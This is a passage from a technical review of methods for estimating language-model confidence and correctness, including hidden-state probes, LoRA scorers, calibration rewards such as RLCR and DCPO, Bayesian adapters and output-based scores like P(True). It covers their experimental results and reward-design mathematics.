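Fine-tuning can pull a model a long way from what it learned in pretraining, so they added a penalty for drifting. At each token of the answer, the original model gives a probability distribution $p$ over the vocabulary and the fine-tuned one gives $q$. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

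$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{m_k},\qquad m=\frac{p+q}{2}$$

The penalty is zero when the two distributions match and grows to at most $\ln 2$ as they diverge. On average across the six models, it cut ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716. Without the penalty, the scorer ranked answers almost as well, but its probabilities were much less well calibrated.

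Kapoor's group tested mainly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, using both its usual multiple-choice form and an open-ended form without the options. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers. In a check on five subjects, the accuracy based on its grades differed from the accuracy based on human grades by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 16.8 for simple string matching. Errors of that size limit how precisely anyone can measure calibration on these answers.

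The results fit the prediction. Probe beat the methods that need no training on multiple-choice questions but not on open-ended ones, where good performance required both the adapters and the prompt. Among the untrained methods, stated probabilities ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained estimators but remained poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling. Agreement among ten samples could be well calibrated, but it ranked answers poorly.

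Fine-tuning also needed surprisingly little data. Kapoor and colleagues varied the number of graded answers from 200 to 20,000 and found that 1,000 worked almost as well as 20,000, with smaller gains beyond about 5,000. A thousand right-or-wrong grades contain at most a thousand bits of information, which is far too little to teach a model which facts are true, so fine-tuning probably redirects an ability the model already has. This partly supports the case for probing, because it implies that most of the relevant knowledge is in the frozen weights. Advocates of fine-tuning can still argue that a small classifier on the last layer can't extract that knowledge.

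### Judging answers or recognising hard questions

An estimator can do fairly well by recognising which questions are hard. To see how much of their result came from this shortcut, Kapoor's group replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect options and kept the original grades. The grades had no connection to the answers shown, so an estimator could learn only which questions the model tended to get wrong. This estimator did about as well as Probe, and much worse than one trained on the real answers. LoRA + Prompt had therefore learned something about whether an answer fits its question, while Probe may not have learned much beyond which questions were hard.

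Another comparison points the same way. General-purpose sentence embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text's meaning, come from separate models with no access to the generator's hidden states. Classifiers trained on embeddings from sBERT and from OpenAI did about as well as Probe on open-ended questions. Whatever Probe found in the generator's last layer, it was no more useful than an outside model's summary of the same text. (The fine-tuned scorers did not depend on self-knowledge either, since some of them could predict another model's errors.)

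Probe also failed to transfer from multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones. On open-ended questions, LoRA + Prompt trained only on multiple choice beat even a Probe trained on open-ended answers. LoRA + Prompt also performed similarly across MMLU's subject areas, although its training data contained almost no social science.

Code was a harder test, because the training data contained none. Three of the models wrote solutions to 62 easy programming problems, and Kapoor and colleagues compared LoRA + Prompt with the same kind of question put to the original model:

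| Model | Solved | ECE, prompt only | ECE, fine-tuned | AUROC, prompt only | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2 of 62 | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 of 62 | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 of 62 | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

Ranking improved for all three models, but calibration got worse for two of them. Llama-2's AUROC means little because it is based on only two correct answers, but its ECE is easier to interpret. If the estimates for Llama-2 were too high throughout, which seems likely, they averaged about 50% on problems that it solved 3% of the time. Fine-tuning on other subjects did not make the scorer's estimates reflect how poorly this model programs.

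Kapoor's group also ran a small user study in which 181 people answered MMLU questions with help from Mistral 7B Instruct. People who saw the fine-tuned confidence scores followed the model more often when its confidence was high, while those shown random scores mostly ignored them. The fine-tuned scores helped the weakest participants most and did less for average accuracy.

The study's main weakness is its probe, which read only the last layer, the worst of the five that Azaria and Mitchell had tried the year before. Kapoor's group did not report probes on other layers, so their experiments don't show how much of the gap a probe on a better layer would close. All six models also date from 2023, and later models may represent correctness more clearly. The study does establish that fine-tuning a copy of a model on about a thousand graded answers gives a good scorer, and that last-layer probes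 on these models were a poor substitute on open-ended questions.

### Teaching a model to state its confidence

Kapoor and colleagues would have preferred a single model that writes answers and also reports its uncertainty. They expected this to be difficult, because the grades would go out of date during training.

Two years earlier, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had avoided this problem in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* by keeping the answers fixed. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to write a confidence such as "61%" after an answer. The answers came from GPT-3 before the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model was, strictly speaking, a separate scorer that gave its estimates in words. But it showed that a model could learn to write calibrated numbers, which a retrained generator must also do.

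Lin's group used arithmetic problems of 21 kinds, divided further by the number of digits and the number format. They sampled 100 questions of each type and used GPT-3's accuracy on that type as each question's confidence label. They point out that this could give "10 × 10 = 100" a low confidence label, because GPT-3 usually got two-digit multiplication wrong. A model trained on these labels learns how hard a type of question is for it, so its estimate is closer to Kadavath's P(IK) than to P(True).

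They trained the model on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems and tested it on two other sets. One consisted of multiplication, division and related problems. The other had questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The Brier scores, where lower is better, were mixed:

| Estimate | Many right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.155 |
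| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

On questions with many right answers, stated confidence was clearly the best method. These questions were the larger shift from the training problems, since GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on them and 21% on the training problems. On multiplication and division, stated confidence was no better than a constant and worse than the untrained answer probability. Lin and colleagues describe the model as moderately calibrated on new tasks, which seems fair for the questions with many right answers but too favorable for multiplication and division.

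"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" also reports evidence that GPT-3 had the relevant information before fine-tuning. With 50 labelled examples in the prompt and no change to its weights, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model. (This test averaged over the five most probable confidence tokens instead of taking the top one.) In a separate comparison, a linear probe on GPT-3 embeddings came close behind stated confidence, with Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.312 against 0.290 on one test set and 0.140 against 0.127 on the other. Like Kapoor's result with a thousand graded answers, this suggests that fine-tuning mostly taught the model to report something it already represented.

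### A reward for honest confidence

Lin's group used supervised fine-tuning because it was easy to run through OpenAI's interface. They considered reinforcement learning more principled, with a reward based on a proper scoring rule (a score, such as the Brier score, that rewards honest estimates). Reinforcement learning also avoids the problem of outdated grades, because it grades each answer as the model produces it.

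Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, took this approach. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer and a confident mistake costs nothing extra. In RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, the model reasons, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence $p$. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus a Brier penalty:

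$$R=y-(p-y)^2$$

A short calculation shows why honesty pays. Suppose the answer has a probability $q$ of being right. With probability $q$ the model receives $1-(1-p)^2$, and otherwise it receives $-p^2$. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=q-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2=2pq-p^2=q^2-(p-q)^2$$

The last term is zero when $p=q$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best confidence to state for any given answer is the true probability that it is right. The expected reward is then $q^2$, which increases with $q$, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the stated confidence is 60%, and 0.20 if it is 100%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns nothing.

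The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that reports its confidence honestly would expect $-q(1-q)$, which is −0.24 for the 60% answer and zero for one that is certain to be wrong. The model could then get a perfect score by giving absurd answers and reporting zero confidence in them. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods allowed this. The choice of penalty matters too. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, the honest 60% answer would earn about −0.07 even with the correctness term, so the absurd answer, which earns zero, would again do better. Giving correctness more weight would shrink the range of probabilities where this happens but never remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

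The proof shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not find it. RLCR may also put less pressure on a model to improve at problems it usually fails. At a stated confidence of $p$, a right answer earns $2p$ more than a wrong one, whereas under the ordinary reward the difference is always 1. If an honest model states 10% confidence on a hard question, a right answer therefore earns only 0.2 more than a wrong one. Some training algorithms rescale rewards in a way that would offset part of this effect.

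Damani's group trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning on its own, with a linear probe on the last layer, and with a separate scorer. The new tasks in the last three columns are six other datasets, including mathematics, trivia and hard science questions.

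| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| With separate scorer | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR is probably the strongest single piece of evidence for fine-tuning the generator. It lost about one point of accuracy on HotpotQA and had the best calibration both there and on new tasks. It also beat a scorer that needed a second full-sized model. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR works well because the model can reason about its doubts before giving a number, can reuse the internal representations it built while solving the problem, and has to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve during training.

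The reward accounts for most of the gain. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty in the same way lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without the analysis. The RLCR model's confidence was also fairly coherent. If a model gives several incompatible answers to the same question on different attempts, its confidence in them should add up to no more than 1. The RLCR model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar tasks.

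The advantage was less clear in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR and the separate scorer both had an ECE of 0.10, but the scorer's AUROC was 0.78 and RLCR's was 0.67. A variant of RLCR matched the scorer's AUROC after brief supervised training on 500 written analyses, but its accuracy on new tasks dropped to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The HotpotQA table also makes RLCR look slightly better than it should, because the probe was again linear and on the last layer. The average probability of the answer's tokens, which requires no extra training, had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, higher than RLCR's, although its ECE without rescaling was 0.36.

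### Separate training signals for reasoning and confidence

RLCR gives one reward to everything the model writes. If the model solves a problem correctly but states a confidence of 20%, the low reward also counts against the reasoning that led to the right answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that this conflict is built in whenever a model is overconfident. Training for calibration then makes high-confidence outputs less likely, and since these are also the outputs most likely to be right, accuracy suffers. (Their derivation holds accuracy fixed when it works out the push towards calibration, though raising accuracy would also narrow the gap.)

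Their method, DCPO, builds on a common algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to each question, and each answer gets an advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. DCPO computes two advantages for each answer. The one for the reasoning and the answer uses only correctness, $y_i$. The one for the confidence that follows, $p_i$, uses the reward

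$$-\left|p_i-t_i\right|,\qquad t_i=\lambda\bar y+(1-\lambda)y_i$$

where $\bar y$ is the share of the group's answers that were right. A mask applies each advantage only to its own tokens, so a badly chosen confidence no longer counts directly against good reasoning. Both signals still update the same weights, however, and can interfere with each other there.

The target $t_i$ combines the answer's own grade with the group's accuracy. Group accuracy is a steadier signal than a single right-or-wrong grade, but it is the same for every answer to a question. If six of eight answers are right and $\lambda=0.5$, the target is 0.875 for the right answers and 0.375 for the wrong ones, so training rewards the model for telling them apart.

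If the model can't tell the eight answers apart, this reward encourages overconfidence, which RLCR's does not. The honest confidence would be 0.75 for every answer. But the average distance to the targets is 0.19 if the model always says 0.75, and 0.125 if it always says 0.875, because six of the eight targets are 0.875. Absolute error is smallest at the median of the targets, whereas squared error is smallest at their mean, which is 0.75. The proof that Ma's group give for honest confidence assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, and absolute error isn't one.

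DCPO nevertheless did well in practice. They trained Qwen3-8B with several methods and averaged the results over five sets of competition-style mathematics problems:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO with one combined signal | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO's advantage over RLCR was mostly in accuracy, since their calibration was similar. How much RLCR reduces accuracy is less certain. It scored about four points below the 60.4% that GRPO reached when the model did not have to state a confidence, but only one point below GRPO under the same conditions as RLCR. Ma and colleagues emphasise a larger drop on one test, from 40.0% to 32.8%, but that test has only 30 problems. Their programming results are stronger evidence that RLCR reduces accuracy. On one benchmark, GRPO solved 32.0% of the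 problems, RLCR 26.7% and DCPO 31.4%.

Researchers are still changing these rewards. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, starts from the RLCR reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, before it settles on an answer.

### Bayesian LoRA and ensembles of adapters

Bayesian LoRA addresses a different kind of uncertainty. When developers fine-tune a model for a particular task with few examples, it often becomes overconfident at that task. Many different adapters would fit a small training set about equally well, and ordinary LoRA picks one of them. Bayesian LoRA keeps a probability distribution over adapters, given the training data $D$, and averages the predictions of $M$ adapters drawn from it:

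$$P(a\mid x,D)\approx\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}P(a\mid x,W_0,\Delta_m),\qquad \Delta_m\sim P(\Delta\mid D)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $a$ an answer, $W_0$ the frozen weights and $\Delta_m$ one adapter. The average becomes less confident when the adapters disagree. The method needs only the task's ordinary training data, so no one has to grade the model's answers.

One simple approach is to train several adapters separately and compare their predictions. *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles* (Balabanov and Linander, 2025) does this with Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions, and uses the ensemble to separate two sources of uncertainty. The first is missing information in the data. If a text mentions an item in a box without describing it, no amount of training will reveal the item's colour, so every adapter's prediction should be uncertain. The second is uncertainty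 about the model, which more training data could reduce. It appears as disagreement between adapters, measured as the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If one adapter gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the disagreement is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both adapters give 0.5 and 0.5, it is zero.

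Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, use less computation by putting the distribution over which components of the adapter are switched on. A rank-8 adapter is a sum of eight simple components, and their method learns how often to switch each one on. At test time, it averages over ten random on-off patterns. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a small version of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The method lowered ECE from 0.170 with ordinary LoRA to 0.078, while accuracy fell from 77.9% to 77.4%. An ensemble of separately trained adapters lowered ECE only to 0.147.

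Temperature scaling, a simpler correction, can sometimes reduce calibration error as much as fine-tuning does. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cut ECE on the same WinoGrande task from 0.308 to 0.049, compared with 0.128 for temperature scaling. But on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, temperature scaling reached 0.046 and the paper's method only 0.092.

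These methods estimate how fully the fine-tuning data determines the answer to a question in the fine-tuned task, which can differ considerably from P(correct). All the adapters start from the same pretrained model, so if that model learned something false, they are likely to give the same wrong answer, and averaging them will leave confidence in that answer high.

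## The case that the model's outputs already carry the signal

Probing and fine-tuning both require graded answers and extra training, but some of the results above suggest that this work can add very little. Untrained output probabilities ranked answers slightly better than Patel's best internal features on multiple-choice questions, and better than RLCR's stated confidence on HotpotQA.

Training pushes a language model to use whatever it has computed to improve its prediction of the next token. So if a prompt makes the next token a verdict on an answer, the model's evidence about that answer should affect the verdict's probability. The model may assign too much probability to "yes", but one or two fitted parameters can correct that bias. If this is right, a probe that beats the model's written answer is mostly using information that is also in the logits, and anyone who can read the logits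 can do without the probe.

### Reading confidence from the outputs

The cheapest estimate uses the probabilities that the generator computed while writing. For an answer with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$ to a question $q$, the mean token log-probability is

$$\bar\ell=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(a_i\mid q,a_{<i})$$

Dividing by $n$ stops long answers from scoring low just because they are long, and $e^{\bar\ell}$ is an average probability per token. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured $\bar\ell$ for Qwen3-1.7B on factual questions. Right answers averaged about −0.10 and wrong ones about −0.15, which correspond to per-token probabilities of 0.90 and 0.86, and the two groups overlapped heavily. The score measures how predictable the wording is, so the model's refusals to answer, which use stock phrases, also scored high.

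P(True), from Kadavath and colleagues, avoids the wording problem by asking the model a new question. The prompt contains the original question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. If $z_T$ and $z_F$ are the logits of the two replies, the estimate is

$$\frac{e^{z_T}}{e^{z_T}+e^{z_F}}=\sigma(z_T-z_F)$$

This is a logit margin passed through the logistic function. It takes one more pass over the text and no training.

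It is easy to get wrong, however. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, examined the default P(True) estimator in lm-polygraph, a software library for uncertainty estimation. The library's prompt labels the replies "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the Qwen3 models usually began with a letter or a label. The library nevertheless read the raw probability of the word "True" at that position. On MMLU questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of about one in ten billion or less. The raw score splits into two parts:

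$$\ln P_T=\ln(P_T+P_F)+\ln\frac{P_T}{P_T+P_F}$$

The first part measures how likely the model was to begin with either word, which need not have anything to do with whether the answer is right, and it can swamp the second. These are the average AUROCs for three Qwen3 models on 500 questions from each dataset:

| What the estimator reads | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of "True" | 0.50 | 0.47 |
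| "True" against "False" at the same position | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| "A" against "B" after a supplied start to the reply | 0.63 | 0.87 |

On TriviaQA, both corrected versions of P(True) beat all fourteen of the library's default single-answer estimators. So when P(True) does badly in a comparison, the cause may be how its value was read from the model's output.

Verbalized confidence requires only the model's text, since the model writes the number itself. The number tends to be too high, and its usefulness depends on the task. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tried several confidence scales on factual questions and got poor results with all of them. They note that verbalized confidence has mainly worked on reasoning tasks.

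Semantic entropy requires several samples and a way to group them by meaning. Suppose the generator answers "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" ten times:

| Sampled answer | Times | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| "1989" | 4 | 1989 |
| "It fell in 1989" | 2 | 1989 |
| "November 1989" | 1 | 1989 |
| "1990" | 2 | 1990 |
| "1991" | 1 | 1991 |

A small language model clusters the answers by predicting, for each pair, whether one entails the other, contradicts it, or neither. Cao and colleagues group two answers together if neither contradicts the other, so "November 1989" joins "1989". The cluster shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy formula given earlier gives 0.80. Treating the five different strings as five answers would give 1.47, and almost half of that would come from differences in wording.

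Semantic entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so the answers "1989" and "1991" both get 0.80. Each answer's cluster share, 0.7 for "1989" and 0.1 for "1991", is closer to an estimate of P(correct).

Cao's group showed the model the clusters as options in a multiple-choice question. They used the resulting score to train their probe, but it also works alone. With eight extra samples per question, its AUROC on TriviaQA was between 0.92 and 0.94 across seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When they listed only the original answer, which amounts to P(True), the AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.89. Without any training, the multiple-choice method also had a better Brier score than a rescaled semantic entropy for every model. It loses its advantage when all the samples agree, because the model then has only one answer to consider.

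### A verdict lost at the threshold

Villuri and colleagues give the most detailed evidence that a probe's advantage can come from a badly placed threshold. They took 30 logical argument structures, worded each for 20 topics, and paired every valid conclusion with a false one that differed by a single edit, such as a negation or a swap of two names. They gave the model the premises and a conclusion, and it had to answer YES or NO. They tested each probe only on argument structures absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising them.

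As described earlier, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES every time. Its answer was therefore right exactly when the conclusion was valid, so any score that ranks the conclusions by validity also ranks the answers by P(correct). The logit margin ranked them well, but its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered YES even to invalid conclusions. Villuri's group fitted one threshold on 29 of the 30 structures and applied it to the one left out, repeating this for each structure.

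| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Putting the threshold at the median margin did just as well for the smallest model. This requires no graded answers, but it does require knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, moving the average margin almost exactly to zero and raising accuracy to 82% while mostly preserving the order of the conclusions. The 8-billion-parameter model had a different problem, which using the margin avoids. It wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies.

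The threshold depends on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the margin's ranking changed much less. A threshold fitted to one phrasing of the question gave only 63% to 75% accuracy on another whose margins were two standard deviations away. When the answers were arbitrary letters instead of words, some margins reversed, and in one case the 4-billion-parameter model's AUROC fell to 0.03. Moving the threshold can't fix a reversal, but a fitted correction that is free to flip the margin's sign could.

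The probe's lead was only 0.008, but there was little room for a larger one. At 8 billion parameters, the margin put about 2.0% of pairs in the wrong order and the probe about 1.1%, so the probe removed roughly two fifths of the remaining mistakes. The confidence interval for the lead only just excludes zero. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 questions wrongly, and the probe classified 63% of these correctly. An uncertainty estimator is meant to find such cases. The experiment shows that most of the information reached the logits, but not that the probe had nothing to add.

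A second task supports the same conclusion. An ant makes several moves on a grid, and the model has to check a claim about where it ends up. With four to six moves, the 0.6-billion-parameter model was close to guessing by either measure, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe. With two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The probe's lead here was larger than for any model in the logic task. This suggests that probes may help most when a model can partly but not reliably solve a problem.

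The grid task also removes a shortcut that was available in the logic task, where a probe could still reach 0.82 without the premises because many of the false conclusions were implausible in themselves. In the grid task, a pair of coordinates alone doesn't show whether it is correct.

### Errors visible in the answer

Villuri's group also asked models to write the conclusions themselves. They trained a classifier on ten features of the visible text, such as its length, its format and whether it looked complete. When they graded the answers by keyword matching, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 on new structures, compared with 0.856 for a probe. When two strong language models graded the answers, the text classifier did much better than the probe for the 4-billion-parameter generator, with AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.818 under the stricter grading.

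The reason was that these models often failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions. Under the strict grading, only 5.5% of the answers were correct. The result would not carry over to short factual answers, where a wrong answer such as "Sydney" looks as complete as the correct one, "Canberra". But it does show that a probe's AUROC means little without a baseline that uses only the text of the same answer. Kapoor's group had similarly found that classifiers on ordinary sentence embeddings matched their last-layer probe.

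Grading by keyword matching can create a false signal. The grade depends partly on how an answer looks, so any representation that captures the answer's appearance will predict the grade, even on new structures.

Villuri's results cover synthetic tasks in English and models with at most 8 billion parameters. In these tasks, the model checks a conclusion against a prompt that contains all the necessary facts, which differs from judging whether it has recalled a fact correctly.

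### What hidden states add to a strong baseline

The usual comparison pits a probe against a single output score. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, instead combined many sources of outside information and measured how much the hidden states added:

$$\Delta_H=\text{AUROC}(S^*+H)-\text{AUROC}(S^*)$$

The baseline $S^*$ combines the answer's identity, form and text with token scores, agreement among samples, stated confidence and features of the prompt. $H$ is the output of a probe. The experiments used two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and two cybersecurity tasks.

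On multiple-choice questions, hidden states added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline included the full response as well as the chosen option. That gain is modest, but its confidence interval (0.026 to 0.052) excludes zero.

In the open-ended task, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its catalogue identifier. Hidden states added only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. But an answer counted as wrong only if it contained an identifier that did not exist, and the same identifiers could appear in the training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones were fake. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, which left almost no room for hidden states to improve the result. The multiple-choice result is therefore a better guide to other tasks.

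Li's baseline is also a trained classifier, fitted to more than 1,700 graded answers in the smaller task. It doesn't need access to hidden states, but it requires as much grading as a probe does. P(True) with a fitted threshold requires much less grading and would save the most work of the output-based methods.

Kazei compared probes with baselines built from features of the question. The probes read the last token of the question, before the model had answered. The baselines used the question's words, length, topic and any year it mentioned, and one also used the benchmark's expected-difficulty label. For Qwen3-1.7B, the correctness probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline over all 784 questions. It was 3.0 points more accurate on questions about events before the model's training cutoff, but 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure questions among them. These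 differences were within the variation between test splits.

This supports the suspicion that some probes mainly recognise hard questions. It is not direct evidence about the model's outputs, because none of the baselines used them, and a deployed system would not have the difficulty label. The result also depends on the model. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe led by 25 points on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, and by about 21 points on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-1.7B, it led by only 4 points on PopQA, and its lead was little bigger for a larger Qwen model, so size does not explain the difference. Kazei points out that Llama 3's developers had trained it to refuse questions that it answered confidently and wrongly, which may have made its hidden states more informative.

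In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) studied a related target, whether irrelevant details in a physics problem would lower the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the right answer. A probe predicted this with an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier using only the entropy of the next token. With 135 groups of problems, the difference could easily have been chance. The probe's lead would have looked much larger against a classifier on the prompt's words, which reached 0.651.

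### A correctness direction and its baseline

The choice of baseline also matters for Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They took 50 questions with known answers and recorded the hidden state after each possible answer. For each question, they subtracted the average state for the wrong answers from the state for the right one, then averaged these differences into a single direction $\hat\delta$. The score of a new answer $a$ is its hidden state's component along that direction:

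$$s(a)=\hat\delta^{\top}\tilde h(q,a)$$

where $\tilde h$ is the hidden state scaled to length 1. This is a linear probe that requires no iterative training. Choosing the highest-scoring option raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 41% to 61% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 48% to 80% for a 7-billion-parameter one. For individual answers, the smaller model's AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability.

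The lower figures in each comparison come from the length-adjusted log-probability of each option's text. That score has the wording problem described earlier, and it is computed without showing the model all the options with letters, the format in which Kadavath's group found good calibration. The direction also did not improve accuracy on free answers. When Armstrong's group used it to choose among five generated answers to each TriviaQA question, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's ordinary answer.

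The largest gains over log-probability, 38 to 52 points, came on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and required a direction fitted to that dataset. In the three smallest models, a direction fitted to science questions gained only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA, so part of the larger gains may come from how the dataset words its true and false answers. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most natural continuation of a passage, the direction fitted to science questions did 11 to 27 points worse than log-probability.

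### Facts that models rank correctly but rarely write

Gekhman and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on the other side. They asked about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. If the correct answer from the dataset was missing, they added it. They then measured how often a score $S$ put a right answer above a wrong one for the same question:

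$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega_q|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega_q}\mathbb{1}\bigl[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\bigr]$$

$\Omega_q$ contains every pair of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$ to question $q$. The fraction of these pairs in which the right answer scores higher is the AUROC within that question, except that ties count as failures.

The study compared a linear probe with the answer's probability, its length-adjusted probability, and P(True). The probe's training questions shared no subjects or answers with the test questions, so it could not just memorise the facts. The probe had the highest average $K$ for all three models on all four types of question. Its relative lead over P(True), the best output score in every case, averaged 40% (14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma). In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the lead was 12.5%.

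One question asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. P(True) was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe ranked both right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above all four wrong ones. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

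*Revealing economic facts (2025)* also reports that linear models trained on hidden states from a few dozen examples often estimated statistics better than the language model's written answers did. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. But written answers are the weakest output baseline, and logits can be much better, as they were for the all-YES model.

### Why the results differ

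A badly placed threshold cannot explain Gekhman's gap. $K$ depends only on the order of the scores, and neither a new threshold nor ordinary rescaling changes that order. The gap therefore reflects information that the probe could use but the output scores did not capture.

The tasks are very different, though. Villuri's larger models were right more than 90% of the time when they gave a readable answer, and the prompt contained everything they needed. Gekhman's models gave a correct ordinary answer to only 21% of their questions on average. The probe's larger lead on short grid problems is consistent with outputs losing more of the evidence when a model is unsure, but neither experiment varied difficulty alone.

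The measures also depend on different abilities. Recognising hard questions raises an AUROC computed across questions, but it cannot raise $K$. All candidate answers to a question share its difficulty, and the features in Kazei's baseline would give them the same score. Hidden states could therefore add little to an AUROC across questions and still help a great deal in choosing between two answers to the same question.

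Gekhman's output scores were also simpler than those in some other studies. The probe was trained on graded examples, while each output score was a single untrained number. P(True) judged one candidate at a time, whereas the method from Cao and colleagues lets the model compare several. Gemma might have told "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" apart if shown both together. A gap also looks larger as a relative increase than as a difference in points. For example, an increase in $K$ from 0.60 to 0.84 would be 24 points, or 40%.

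The probe's gain was much smaller when it was used to choose an answer. Picking the sample with the highest probe score gave 23.7% accuracy on average, compared with 22.3% for the sample with the highest probability and 21.2% for the ordinary answer. A perfect scorer would have reached 44.3% with the same samples. Gekhman's group did not report this test for P(True), their best output score, so we don't know whether the probe chooses answers better than P(True) does.

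## How much accuracy fine-tuning adds over a probe

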